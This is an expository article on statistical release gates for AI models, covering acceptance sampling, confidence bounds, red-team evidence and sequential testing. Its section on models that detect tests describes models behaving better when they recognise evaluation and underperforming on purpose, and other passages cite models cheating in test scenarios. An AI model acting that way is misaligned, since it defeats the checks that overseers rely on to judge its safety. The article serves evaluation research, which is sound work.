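# Statistical release gates for frequently updated AI models

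## The release decision and the errors it can make

An AI developer must decide whether to release each new version of a model or hold it back. Tests inform the decision, but they cover only a small sample of what users will later do with the model, so the developer can release a bad version or hold back a good one. Factories face the same kind of choice when an inspector examines part of a batch and must accept or reject the whole.

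AI developers now face this choice every few weeks. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) lists two OpenAI releases a week apart, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. As recently as April, the six-week gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 counted as extremely fast. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) attributed that pace to fierce competition for business customers and a habit of improving models through continuous, incremental updates.

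### What counts as a version

Announced models are only some of the versions to count. A *version* here is one fixed configuration of a model and whatever shapes its output: the weights (the numbers set during training), the instructions, the tools and the filters. Any change to these makes a new version, even if the product's name stays the same. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use almost the same definition for AI agents that analyse data, with a version fixing the model, the prompts and the available tools.

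OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four such changes in under four weeks, each producing a new version under an unchanged name. On 10 January 2026, the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings and, by mistake, at a third. On 22 January, it updated the instructions that set the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant. It made another small cut to thinking time on 3 February and corrected the January mistake on 4 February.

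A single change can have a large effect. Sun and colleagues cite an agent that tests hypotheses and should wrongly report a finding at most 10% of the time. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 in that agent raised its estimated error rate on one benchmark from 8.2% to 78%.

A *candidate* is a version awaiting a release decision. The *requirement* is the property a version must have to deserve release. A *release gate* is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns test results into a decision to release or hold. The rule must also cover missing results. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a paper on a small language model that trains on problems it sets itself, uses a gate that counts any unmeasured check as failed. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. In that gate, missing evidence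 can lead to human review but never to release.

### Absolute and relative requirements

An absolute requirement sets a fixed limit, often a maximum *failure rate*, which is the share of uses in which a version does what the requirement forbids. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate of this type, with a threshold for each of five quality dimensions. The gate releases a build that meets all five thresholds, sends a build that narrowly misses a threshold to the engineers, and immediately rejects a build that scores far below one (for instance, under 70% of the target).

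Under a relative requirement, the candidate must be no worse than the version in service, usually with a stated margin allowed. *The Frontier Must Grow* allows accuracy on the test questions from each earlier release to drop by at most 5 percentage points. Zeloni and colleagues compute the probability that the candidate's pass rate is more than 3 points below the current version's, and block the release when this probability reaches 80%.

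A candidate can meet one kind of requirement and fail the other. Suppose the ceiling is 1 failure in 1,000 uses. If the version in service fails 3 times in 1,000 uses and the candidate fails twice, the candidate is an improvement but still exceeds the ceiling. If the version in service fails once in 10,000 uses and the candidate fails five times, the candidate is below the ceiling but fails five times as often as the version it would replace.

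A margin of 3 percentage points may be sensible for a pass rate of 85%, but the same margin can be too wide when failures are rare. If a failure should occur at most once in 1,000 uses, the rate could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 30 in 1,000 without exceeding the margin.

### False release and false hold

A *false release* puts a version that violates the requirement into service, and a *false hold* keeps back a version that meets it. In quality control, the probabilities of these errors are called the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, respectively, after the party each error harms. Pollanen (2026) points out in *The Price of Correlated Tests* that the common rule "every test must pass" guards against false releases but does not control false holds.

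The two errors seldom do equal harm. For Zeloni and colleagues, an unnecessary review takes some of a consultant's time, while an unnoticed regression causes an incident in live use, so they designed their gate to favour review. In simulations where the candidate was worse, the stricter setting of their gate still released it 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive gate. Their test sets contain between tens and a few hundred cases, which is normal for a client project but small for detecting regressions.

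The running example is a developer that ships 26 versions a year, one every two weeks, which is slightly slower than Google DeepMind's pace in the autumn of 2026. The developer requires that at most 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a serious failure.

Developers can already estimate failure rates on this scale before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does it. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the candidate model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for live use. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

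A failure rate always refers to a particular set of uses, and the requirement has to name that set. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, reports that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, averaged over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote. Readers can use those figures to compare the models, but not to determine whether either would meet a ceiling of 1 failure in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

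### Failure counts and confidence bounds

Suppose the developer runs *n* test conversations with a candidate, and each one fails with the same probability *p*, however the others turn out. Statisticians call these *independent trials*. The number of failures *X* then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If a candidate's failure rate is exactly at the ceiling (*p* = 0.001), the developer should expect one failure in 1,000 conversations, but will see none with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A candidate with three times the permitted failure rate will complete 1,000 conversations without a failure about 5% of the time. A clean run of that length is therefore weak evidence that a candidate meets the requirement.

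A *one-sided confidence bound* makes this precise. The exact upper bound is the failure rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have had only a small, preselected probability. That probability is the *significance level*, written α and often set at 5%. For zero failures the bound solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = α, which gives roughly 3/*n*. Some values for α = 5%:

- no failures in 1,000 conversations: a bound of 3.0 per 1,000;
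- no failures in 2,995 conversations: a bound just under 1 per 1,000;
- one failure in 2,995 conversations: a bound of about 1.6 per 1,000.

Suppose the gate releases a candidate only when the bound is at or below the ceiling. Any candidate that violates the requirement then passes with probability at most 5%. This probability describes the procedure over repeated use. If the developer repeatedly tested the same bad candidate on fresh conversations, it would pass at most about 5 tests in 100. The worst case is a candidate barely over the ceiling. A candidate that fails at twice the permitted rate would get through 2,995 conversations without a failure in only about 1 test in 400.

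This protection also holds back good candidates. With 2,995 conversations and no failure allowed, a candidate whose true failure rate is half the ceiling has a 78% chance of a false hold. To pass 80% of the time, a candidate needs a true failure rate of about 7.5 per 100,000, roughly one-thirteenth of the ceiling. The developer can reduce false holds by running more conversations and allowing a few failures. In quality control, the choice of these two numbers is called a sampling plan.

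All these figures depend on the trials being independent. If twenty test conversations are variations on one prompt, a candidate that mishandles that prompt may fail all twenty, and the twenty results give little more information than one. *The Frontier Must Grow* deals with this by counting each family of related test items once.

The trials must also resemble real use. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. After release they measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. In the running example, this error would not have changed the decision, since both rates are below the ceiling of 100 per 100,000. Under a ceiling of 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have supported a false release.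 A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error, so a larger sample from the same flawed simulation would only have made the wrong answer seem more certain.

### How many passed versions are bad

The 5% in the previous calculation is the chance that a bad version passes. Anyone assessing a version already in service will probably want to know the chance that a version that passed is bad. These two probabilities are easy to confuse, but the second depends on what fraction of the candidates were bad.

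The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates put through the gate just described. Bad candidates have a failure rate barely over the ceiling and pass 5% of the time. Good ones have a failure rate of about 7.5 per 100,000 and pass 80% of the time.

| Bad candidates among 1,000 | Bad candidates that pass | Good candidates that pass | Share of passed versions that are bad |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
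| 20 | 1 | 784 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 720 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 5.9% |
| 900 | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 980 | 49 | 16 | 75% |

Every row uses the same gate with the same 5% error rate. A developer can trust a pass almost completely when nearly all candidates are sound, but when nearly all are unsound, three out of four released versions violate the requirement.

Pollanen considers a pool with an even larger share of flawed candidates, 1,000 for every 10 good ones. For 99% of the cleared candidates to be acceptable, a good candidate must be about 10,000 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. With the gate in the table, it is only 16 times as likely. Pollanen has in mind a training run that yields hundreds of intermediate models, few of them fit for use. A candidate that engineers have already selected and repaired probably comes from a better pool, but a developer that has never checked its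 models after release has little basis for estimating how much better.

Some gates report the second kind of probability directly. Zeloni and colleagues, for example, compute the probability, given the data, that the candidate has become worse. This calculation needs a prior, which is an assumption about pass rates made before any test. Their prior treats every pass rate as equally likely, so evidence from earlier versions does not influence the result. Such a gate still assumes a base rate, but it does so in the prior, where a reviewer can at least see it and object to it.

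### From one decision to twenty-six

A 5% chance of passing a bad candidate may be acceptable for a single decision, but the developer in the example makes 26 a year. If all 26 candidates were bad and each independently had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that none passed would be 0.95^26, or about 26%, so the chance of at least one false release in the year would be about 74%. Sun and colleagues give the general formula 1 − (1 − η)^*G* for the probability that at least one of *G* bad versions passes when each passes with probability η. This probability approaches 1 as *G* grows.

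The assumption that every candidate is bad is deliberately harsh. If half of them were bad, the figure would be 49%, and with three bad candidates in the year it would be 14%. But 26 may be too low a count, because a developer that holds back a candidate will usually rework and resubmit it, and each submission counts as a new candidate with a new chance of passing. If the repairs do not work, a bad candidate submitted sixty times has a 95% chance of passing at least once.

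False holds also accumulate. If all 26 candidates in a year were good and each had a 20% chance of a false hold, the developer should expect about five false holds and would have a 0.3% chance of avoiding them altogether. With two weeks between versions, a hold can easily last until the next candidate is ready. Delays to good versions would then create commercial pressure to loosen the gate.

The 74% figure also assumes that the candidates' results are independent. Successive versions share training data and code, so if the tests miss a fault in March, they may well miss it again in April. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of false releases, which stays at 1.3, but it may cause them to cluster, with several in one year and none in another.

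Limiting the risk of error to 5% for each candidate is a different guarantee from limiting it to 5% for the year. A yearly limit requires the developer to divide the permitted risk (the error budget) among its decisions. Acceptance sampling fixes the number of trials beforehand, while sequential testing examines results as they arrive and may stop early. Both methods raise the question of which guarantees a gate can provide for one version and which for the whole series.

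## Acceptance sampling applied to a single version

Acceptance sampling, the factory practice of judging a batch by a sample, took its present form largely during the Second World War. The US Army and Navy had separate schemes at the time, and Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) trace today's international rules to a 1950 military standard that was a compromise between the two. They report that regular inspection of finished goods has become rarer in recent decades, but regulators still require makers of medicines, medical devices and food to use sampling.

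### Lots, plans and the operating characteristic curve

Inspectors call the batch a *lot*. A later edition of the military standard, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), requires each lot, as far as practicable, to contain units of a single type made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time.

Under a sampling plan (*n*, *c*), the inspector draws *n* items at random, tests them, and accepts the lot if at most *c* fail. If each item fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 0 to *c* failures:

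$$P_{\text{pass}}(p)=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The *operating characteristic curve* plots this probability against *p*. A perfect test would pass every lot up to the limit and none beyond it, so its curve would drop vertically from 1 to 0. A sampling plan's curve slopes down instead, and a larger sample makes it steeper.

A designer usually chooses a plan by fixing two points on the curve, a low failure rate at which the plan should nearly always accept and a higher one at which it should nearly always reject. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (Klauenberg, Müller and Elster, 2021) does this for measuring instruments such as water and electricity meters. A European directive sets the two rates at 1% and 7%. The smallest plan that keeps both risks at or below 5% tests 109 instruments and allows three failures. Its producer's risk is 2.4% and its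 consumer's risk is 4.9%.

Official guidance on the same directive reverses the condition for good lots, so lots with a 1% failure rate must pass *less* than 95% of the time. This interpretation puts no upper limit on the producer's risk. Müller (2019), in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, calculated the plans that satisfy it. The smallest plan tests 42 instruments and allows no failures. It rejects lots with a 7% failure rate as reliably as the directive requires, but it also rejects 34% of lots with a 1% failure rate. A developer writing a release gate should therefore state a maximum for each risk.

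The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the lot. Müller found that 42 instruments are enough for a lot of any size, and that a smaller sample is enough only for lots of fewer than 3,064. For the same reason, a developer whose model has a billion conversations a month needs no more trials than one whose model has a million.

### Plans for the running example

The running example has a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and its plan allows no failures in 2,995 trials, which engineers call *zero-failure testing*. Even a version that fails once in 5,000 conversations, a fifth of the permitted rate, passes only about 55% of the time.

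To hold both risks near 5%, the developer needs about 9,150 trials with up to four failures allowed. The table gives points on the two operating characteristic curves.

| True failure rate | Passes with 2,995 trials, no failures allowed | Passes with 9,150 trials, four failures allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 96% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
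| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Intermediate plans can keep the same 5% risk of passing a version whose failure rate is at the ceiling. A plan with about 4,740 trials and one failure allowed would pass the 1-in-5,000 version 75% of the time, and one with about 6,290 trials and two failures allowed would pass it 87% of the time.

Even the larger plan passes a version at half the ceiling only about half the time. For such a version to pass 95% of the time, the developer would need about 31,400 trials, with up to 22 failures allowed. The number of trials needed depends on the gap between the good and bad rates as well as on how rare the failures are. With 26 versions a year, the plan with 9,150 trials takes about 238,000 conversations annually. A sequential test can lower the average number of trials by stopping early.

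Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, argue for allowing no failures. Their example is software that estimates shoppers' ages at a till and must flag everyone under 18. They set the age threshold just high enough to catch every under-age face in the test, then count how many adults the software clears. In their simulation, one outlier in a test with 600 under-age faces pushed the threshold to 26.9 years, compared with 25.1 years in a test with 1,500. They accept this sensitivity because, in their view, an allowance for failures mixes tolerance of a bad classifier with tolerance of bad test images. The argument is weaker when the requirement is stated as a rate. A version that fails in 1 in 5,000 conversations meets the requirement but will still fail about twice in 9,150, so a rule that rejects a version for any failure enforces a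 stricter requirement than the stated one.

### Inspection rules that follow the record

Factories usually inspect a long series of lots, and the standards adjust the plan to the supplier's record. The current rules are in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), known as ISO 2859-1, whose third edition appeared in January 2026. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Inspection starts at a normal level and then changes as follows:

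- **Tightened inspection** begins when two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail. Normal inspection returns after five consecutive lots pass.
- **Sampling stops** when five lots have failed under tightened inspection. It resumes only after the producer has taken corrective action.
- **Reduced inspection** is available after a good run. The Department of Defense required ten accepted lots, few defects among them and steady production. The chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* instead uses a score that must reach 30. A single failed lot brings back normal inspection.
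- **Skip-lot inspection** lets some lots through untested. In ISO's final draft of the 2026 edition, it becomes possible after ten consecutive lots have met the criteria, and the inspector then checks two lots in five, chosen at random. The producer and the product must also qualify.

BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1996), the British edition of ISO's introductory guide, explains that a producer gets the benefit of the doubt under normal inspection but loses it if its lots keep failing.

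A developer who borrows these tables needs to know which limit they use. ISO indexes its plans by the *acceptance quality limit*, the worst tolerable failure rate for a continuing series of lots. A single lot at that limit has a fairly high probability of passing, and the switch to tightened inspection protects the consumer if such lots keep arriving. For isolated lots, a companion standard uses the *limiting quality*, a failure rate at which a lot should seldom pass. According to BSI, a supplier must usually keep its failure rate below a quarter of the limiting quality for its lots to pass regularly.

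The ceiling of 1 in 1,000 in the running example is a limiting quality. If the developer looked up 0.1% as an acceptance quality limit, the resulting plan would pass most versions at the ceiling.

The switching rules also work badly with a zero-failure plan. Suppose every version fails in one of every 5,000 conversations, well within the requirement. With 2,995 trials and no failures allowed, there is a 74% chance that at least two of the first five versions fail the test and trigger tightened inspection. With 9,150 trials and four failures allowed, the chance is about 1.4%.

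### The argument for using these plans on AI versions

The case for applying the method to AI rests on an analogy in which a version in use is the lot, a conversation is an item and a serious failure is a defect. The pass probabilities in the table hold for an AI version if:

- the conversations with one version, under one pattern of use, form a well-defined lot;
- the developer draws its test conversations at random from that use;
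- the results of the trials are independent;
- the grader recognises every failure.

The switching and skip-lot rules also depend on the premise that successive versions come from a stable process. Each of these premises is open to objection.

### Whether a version in use is a lot

ISO's sampling schemes cover services, data and administrative procedures as well as goods, so a set of conversations could in principle be treated as a lot. A model version is also more uniform than most factory lots, since every user gets the same weights, instructions and filters.

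A factory lot already exists when an inspector samples it, but a developer must decide whether to release a model version before users have any conversations with it. The developer can only sample substitutes, such as past or simulated conversations, which may not match how people will use the version. People may also find new uses for it after release, which can change the failure rate even if the version stays the same.

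An average can also hide a bad part of the lot. BSI warns that mixing goods from several sources can mask marginal quality from one of them. Suppose 5% of conversations concern medication, and the version fails in 1 of every 100 of those. Those failures add only 0.5 per 1,000 conversations overall, so the version can meet the ceiling while failing these users ten times as often as the ceiling allows. The developer can treat medication questions as a separate lot with its own requirement, but each lot needs its own 9,150 trials.

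### Whether the trials are random draws from real use

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how the test mix affects measured accuracy, using an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. The accuracy is 90.7% when cats and dogs appear in the proportion found in Germany. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results to match that proportion.

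Weighting works only for kinds of input that the test contains. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. On a measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 among themselves but only 0.057 against the real queries. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no upper limit on failures under another unless a further assumption links the two. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

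Truly random draws can still miss a rare condition. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) examines programs synthesised from examples to simulate an environment. Sixty of them lacked the code for a rare mode of that environment. When researchers tested these programs on fresh samples, the 25 whose sample did not contain the mode passed, and the other 35 failed. For a language model, a fault whose trigger occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000 has a 40% chance of never appearing in 9,150 trials. Missing the fault is acceptable under a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, because the fault alone cannot push the rate over the limit, but it is serious if the fault should never occur.

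### Models that detect tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which a factory part cannot do. The test conversations then no longer represent real use, however carefully the developer selected them. Kaur cites earlier work showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect.

Suppose a version fails in 1 of every 500 live conversations, twice the permitted rate, but recognises 90% of test conversations as tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in the test is then 1 in 5,000, and it would pass the plan with 9,150 trials 96% of the time. Without detection, it would pass less than once in 10,000 tests. The 90% is illustrative, since Kaur does not estimate how often models detect tests.

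More trials make this problem worse. They measure the test failure rate more precisely, and that rate is well below the ceiling, so a larger plan is even more certain to pass the version. If the model recognises every test, even an unlimited number of trials provides no information about live failures. Similarly, Kaur uses information theory to argue that if the model switches to a single policy once it infers that it is under test, all later results depend on that policy. Combining many tests then yields no more information than the policy itself reveals.

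The developer can try to make tests harder for the model to recognise, for instance by drawing them from real traffic. The developer also needs to measure how often the model still recognises them, because the failure count does not show this.

### Whether the trials are independent

The formula works even when some conversations are more likely to fail than others, as long as the developer draws each one afresh at random from all use. Each draw then has the same average chance of failing. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of failure also varies for real age estimators, since some faces are harder than others, and they treat their sample sizes as a rule of thumb.

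Test sets built from templates are a bigger problem, since a family of paraphrases tends to fail together. Kaur uses the standard correction from survey statistics, in which the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 2,995 prompts provide as much information as about 1,576 independent ones. A version with a failure rate at the ceiling would then pass the zero-failure test about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

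Kaur describes this correction as approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly with a *beta-binomial* distribution, which lets the failure rate vary between families. With the same inputs, that model gives a consumer's risk of 12%. The simple correction therefore overstates the risk in this case, but 12% is still more than double the uncorrected figure. In the extreme case where all ten prompts in a family always succeed or fail together, the version would pass 74% of the time.

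Readers can rarely make such a correction from published results. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gives only the number of prompts affected, not the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is what users experience. In nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none that was reported with the dependence between results.

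### Whether the grader recognises failures

Deciding whether a reply is a serious failure often takes judgement, unlike measuring a machined part with a gauge. A developer with thousands of conversations to check will usually leave that judgement to an automated grader.

If the grader misses one failure in five, a version at the ceiling appears to fail only 0.8 times per 1,000 conversations, and it would pass the 9,150-trial plan 15% of the time instead of 5%. False alarms lower the chance of passing. If the grader wrongly flags 1 good conversation in 1,000, a version that never fails will pass only 5% of the time.

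The grader's false alarms are easier to correct than its misses, because people can review the few conversations it flags but will not see the failures it overlooks. The developer can estimate the miss rate by hiding known failures among the test conversations, and can then enlarge the sample to compensate. If the grader misses one failure in five, the developer needs about 11,440 trials instead of 9,150. This correction assumes that new failures are as easy to detect as the planted ones, which is doubtful for a fault that nobody has seen before.

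### Whether versions come from a stable process

ISO intends its scheme for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. If a producer uses several processes, ISO applies the scheme to each separately. Göb and colleagues express the same assumption mathematically by assuming that all items fail independently with the same fixed probability.

AI developers change the process on purpose. New training data or a new tool may alter the failure rate between versions, so ten passes in a row are little evidence that the eleventh version has no new fault. If the developer in the example revised its training method every quarter, each method would yield only six or seven versions, too few to qualify for skip-lot inspection under a strict reading of the rules. Faults shared by related versions are another problem for skip-lot rules.

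This objection does not affect a test of a single version. The plan with 9,150 trials treats each version as an isolated lot, and its 5% consumer's risk holds regardless of how the version was produced. The developer gives up the reduced testing that a good record would allow in a factory.

### What a clean result proves

Göb and colleagues consider the two risks useful for designing a plan but useless for judging a particular lot after the test. Kaur instead calculates how much the test result should change a developer's beliefs.

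Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the version is unsafe and fails at rate *p*. Under the second, it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate *rp*, with *r* usually set at one half. The *likelihood ratio* of a test without failures is the probability of that result for the unsafe version divided by its probability for the acceptable one:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}$$

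The odds that the version is unsafe, multiplied by this ratio, give the odds after the test. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the ratio is 0.77, close to the value of 1 that means no evidence at all. To push the ratio down to a threshold *τ*, the developer needs

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\frac{1-p}{1-rp}}\;\approx\;\frac{-\ln\tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

If a false release is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the version is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. The threshold is therefore 1/*L* divided by the odds before the test. With even odds before the test and *L* = 100, the threshold is 0.01. The table compares Kaur's sample sizes for this threshold with those for a 5% bound.

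| Unsafe failure rate | Clean trials for a 5% bound | Clean trials for a threshold of 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on the prior odds. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 4,800 would be enough if the developer believed beforehand that one candidate in ten was unsafe, but it would need about 13,600 if it believed that nine in ten were.

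These figures show when a clean result would be convincing, but not how often a good version would produce one. With *r* at one half, the acceptable version fails once in 2,000 conversations and has only a 1% chance of completing 9,204 without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 180,000 conversations. Used as a release gate, the formula would reject too many good versions, a fault of any zero-failure plan that is more severe here.

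The likelihood ratio can also account for failures. When *r* is one half, each failure doubles the odds that the version is unsafe, and about 1,386 more clean trials are needed to bring the odds back to their previous level.

The same method shows that passing results can differ greatly as evidence. Under the plan with 9,150 trials, a version passes with four or fewer failures. Zero failures lower the odds that its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 5,000 by a factor of about 1,500, but four failures lower them by a factor of only 2.4. A developer should therefore record the number of failures along with the verdict.

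All the sample sizes in the table assume independent trials. With families of ten prompts and a within-family correlation of 0.1, the simple correction raises the required sample size from 9,204 to about 17,500, and the beta-binomial model raises it to about 13,200. Kaur states the independence assumption and gives correlation within families as a reason to expect the true requirement to be higher.

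### The limit for rare harms

Kaur defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the largest shift in the odds that a single result can produce within a given testing budget. If the developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a perfect result cannot meet a threshold of 0.01 when the unsafe failure rate is below about 9 in 100,000. Even halving the odds requires an unsafe rate of at least 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

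A larger trial budget lowers the limit, and 100,000 trials may already be too low an estimate of that budget. The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues averaged some 325,000 conversations per release. If those were all independent, the limit for a threshold of 0.01 would drop to about 3 in 100,000. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would still be far below that limit.

BSI says that some dangerous defects are so important that every item needs checking, rather than just a sample, if the check does not destroy the item. An AI developer cannot check every conversation before release, because the conversations have not happened yet.

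A developer can also get around the limit by using a stricter grader. If the grader counts borderline replies as failures too, the measured failure rate rises and fewer trials are needed. Kaur regards this as the only way to measure a rare harm with an ordinary benchmark. The developer would then have evidence about borderline replies, and would need separate reason to believe that they become rarer when serious failures do.

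### More discriminating tests

The limit applies when testers wait for failures to occur. A *red team*, a group that tries to provoke failures, can do much better. Kaur describes a red-team procedure by two probabilities, *q*₁ of provoking a failure in an unsafe model and *q*₀ of provoking one in an acceptable model. These probabilities replace the two failure rates in the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Three campaigns without a success reduce the odds to less than 1% of their original value.

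A failed campaign provides evidence only if its success rate differs between the two kinds of model. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure is equally likely either way. Five failed campaigns with success rates of 90% and 85% provide less evidence than one failed campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real red team.

The independence assumption also applies here, but to campaigns instead of prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur considers counting single prompts as trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

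The developer must also measure both rates. Measuring *q*₁ requires a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate against them. The measured rate may not carry over to a new version, because the new version's fault may be harder to provoke or the version may detect the test. If the true *q*₁ were 50% instead of 90%, three unsuccessful campaigns would lower the odds by a factor of about 6, not the 729 the developer believed.

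A campaign tests whether determined people can make the model do something dangerous, while the requirement in the running example concerns how often ordinary conversations go wrong. To estimate that rate, the developer still needs thousands of conversations drawn from ordinary use.

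## Sequential testing of a single version

The plan with 9,150 trials produces a decision only at the end, even if the first few hundred conversations already contain several failures. A *sequential test* could stop at that point, under a rule fixed in advance. Without such a rule, a developer who keeps checking the results of a fixed-sample test will release more bad versions than the test's stated error rate suggests.

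### Repeated looks at a fixed-sample test

Suppose the developer starts with the zero-failure plan of 2,995 trials. If the candidate does not pass, the developer continues to 4,740 trials, where the 5% plan allows one failure, and then to 6,290 (two failures), 7,750 (three) and 9,150 (four). The developer releases the candidate as soon as it satisfies any of these plans.

A version at the ceiling has a 5% chance of passing each plan on its own. Its chances of first passing at each stage are 5.0%, 2.6%, 1.8%, 1.4% and 1.1%, which add up to about 12%. Later stages add less because they reuse earlier results, but the total keeps growing. With no limit on the number of stages, a version exactly at the ceiling is certain to pass eventually.

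In what statisticians call *optional stopping*, the results of a test influence when it ends. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* raises this problem for rankings in which people compare pairs of answers until one model seems better.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025) tried repeated looks on real models in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They compared each of three unchanged models with itself, running a standard fixed-sample test after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000. The test raised a false alarm in 2 of 24 runs for each of two models and in none for the third. That total of 4 in 72 runs is close to the nominal 5%, so the case against repeated looks rests more on the mathematics than on this experiment.

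One remedy is to plan a few looks in advance and make each one stricter. If each of five looks carries a 1% risk, the total risk cannot exceed 5%. Clinical trials often use more refined versions, called *group-sequential* designs. Lindon, who works at Netflix, considers them a poor fit for monitoring live traffic, where results arrive continuously and engineers want to stop a bad release at once.

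### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a look after every trial. He worked on it during the Second World War at Columbia University, where his group wanted a more efficient method of industrial quality control. In the running example, it has three steps:

1. The developer chooses a good failure rate, 1 in 5,000, and a bad one, 1 in 1,000.
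2. After each trial, the developer updates the likelihood ratio of the bad rate to the good one.
3. The test accepts the candidate if the ratio falls to a lower boundary and rejects it if the ratio rises to an upper one. Between the boundaries, the developer runs another trial.

After *n* trials with *k* failures, the ratio is

$$\Lambda_n=\left(\frac{0.001}{0.0002}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9998}\right)^{n-k}$$

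Each failure multiplies the ratio by 5, and each success by about 0.9992. With both risks at 5%, Wald's boundaries are 0.05/0.95 = 1/19 and 0.95/0.05 = 19.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A failure adds ln 5 = 1.6094, a success subtracts 0.00080048, and the boundaries lie at −2.9444 and +2.9444. A candidate without failures therefore needs 2.9444 / 0.00080048 ≈ 3,680 trials to pass. Each failure raises this number by 1.6094 / 0.00080048 ≈ 2,010.

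| Failures so far | Test accepts at trial | Test rejects if the latest failure came by trial |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,679 | – |
| 1 | 5,690 | never |
| 2 | 7,702 | 344 |
| 3 | 9,714 | 2,356 |
| 4 | 11,725 | 4,368 |

One failure can never reject a candidate, but two failures in the first 344 trials do. A badly broken version that fails in 1 of every 100 conversations is rejected after just over 200 trials on average.

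### The expected number of trials

Wald also approximated the average length of the test as the expected final value of the log ratio divided by its expected change per trial.

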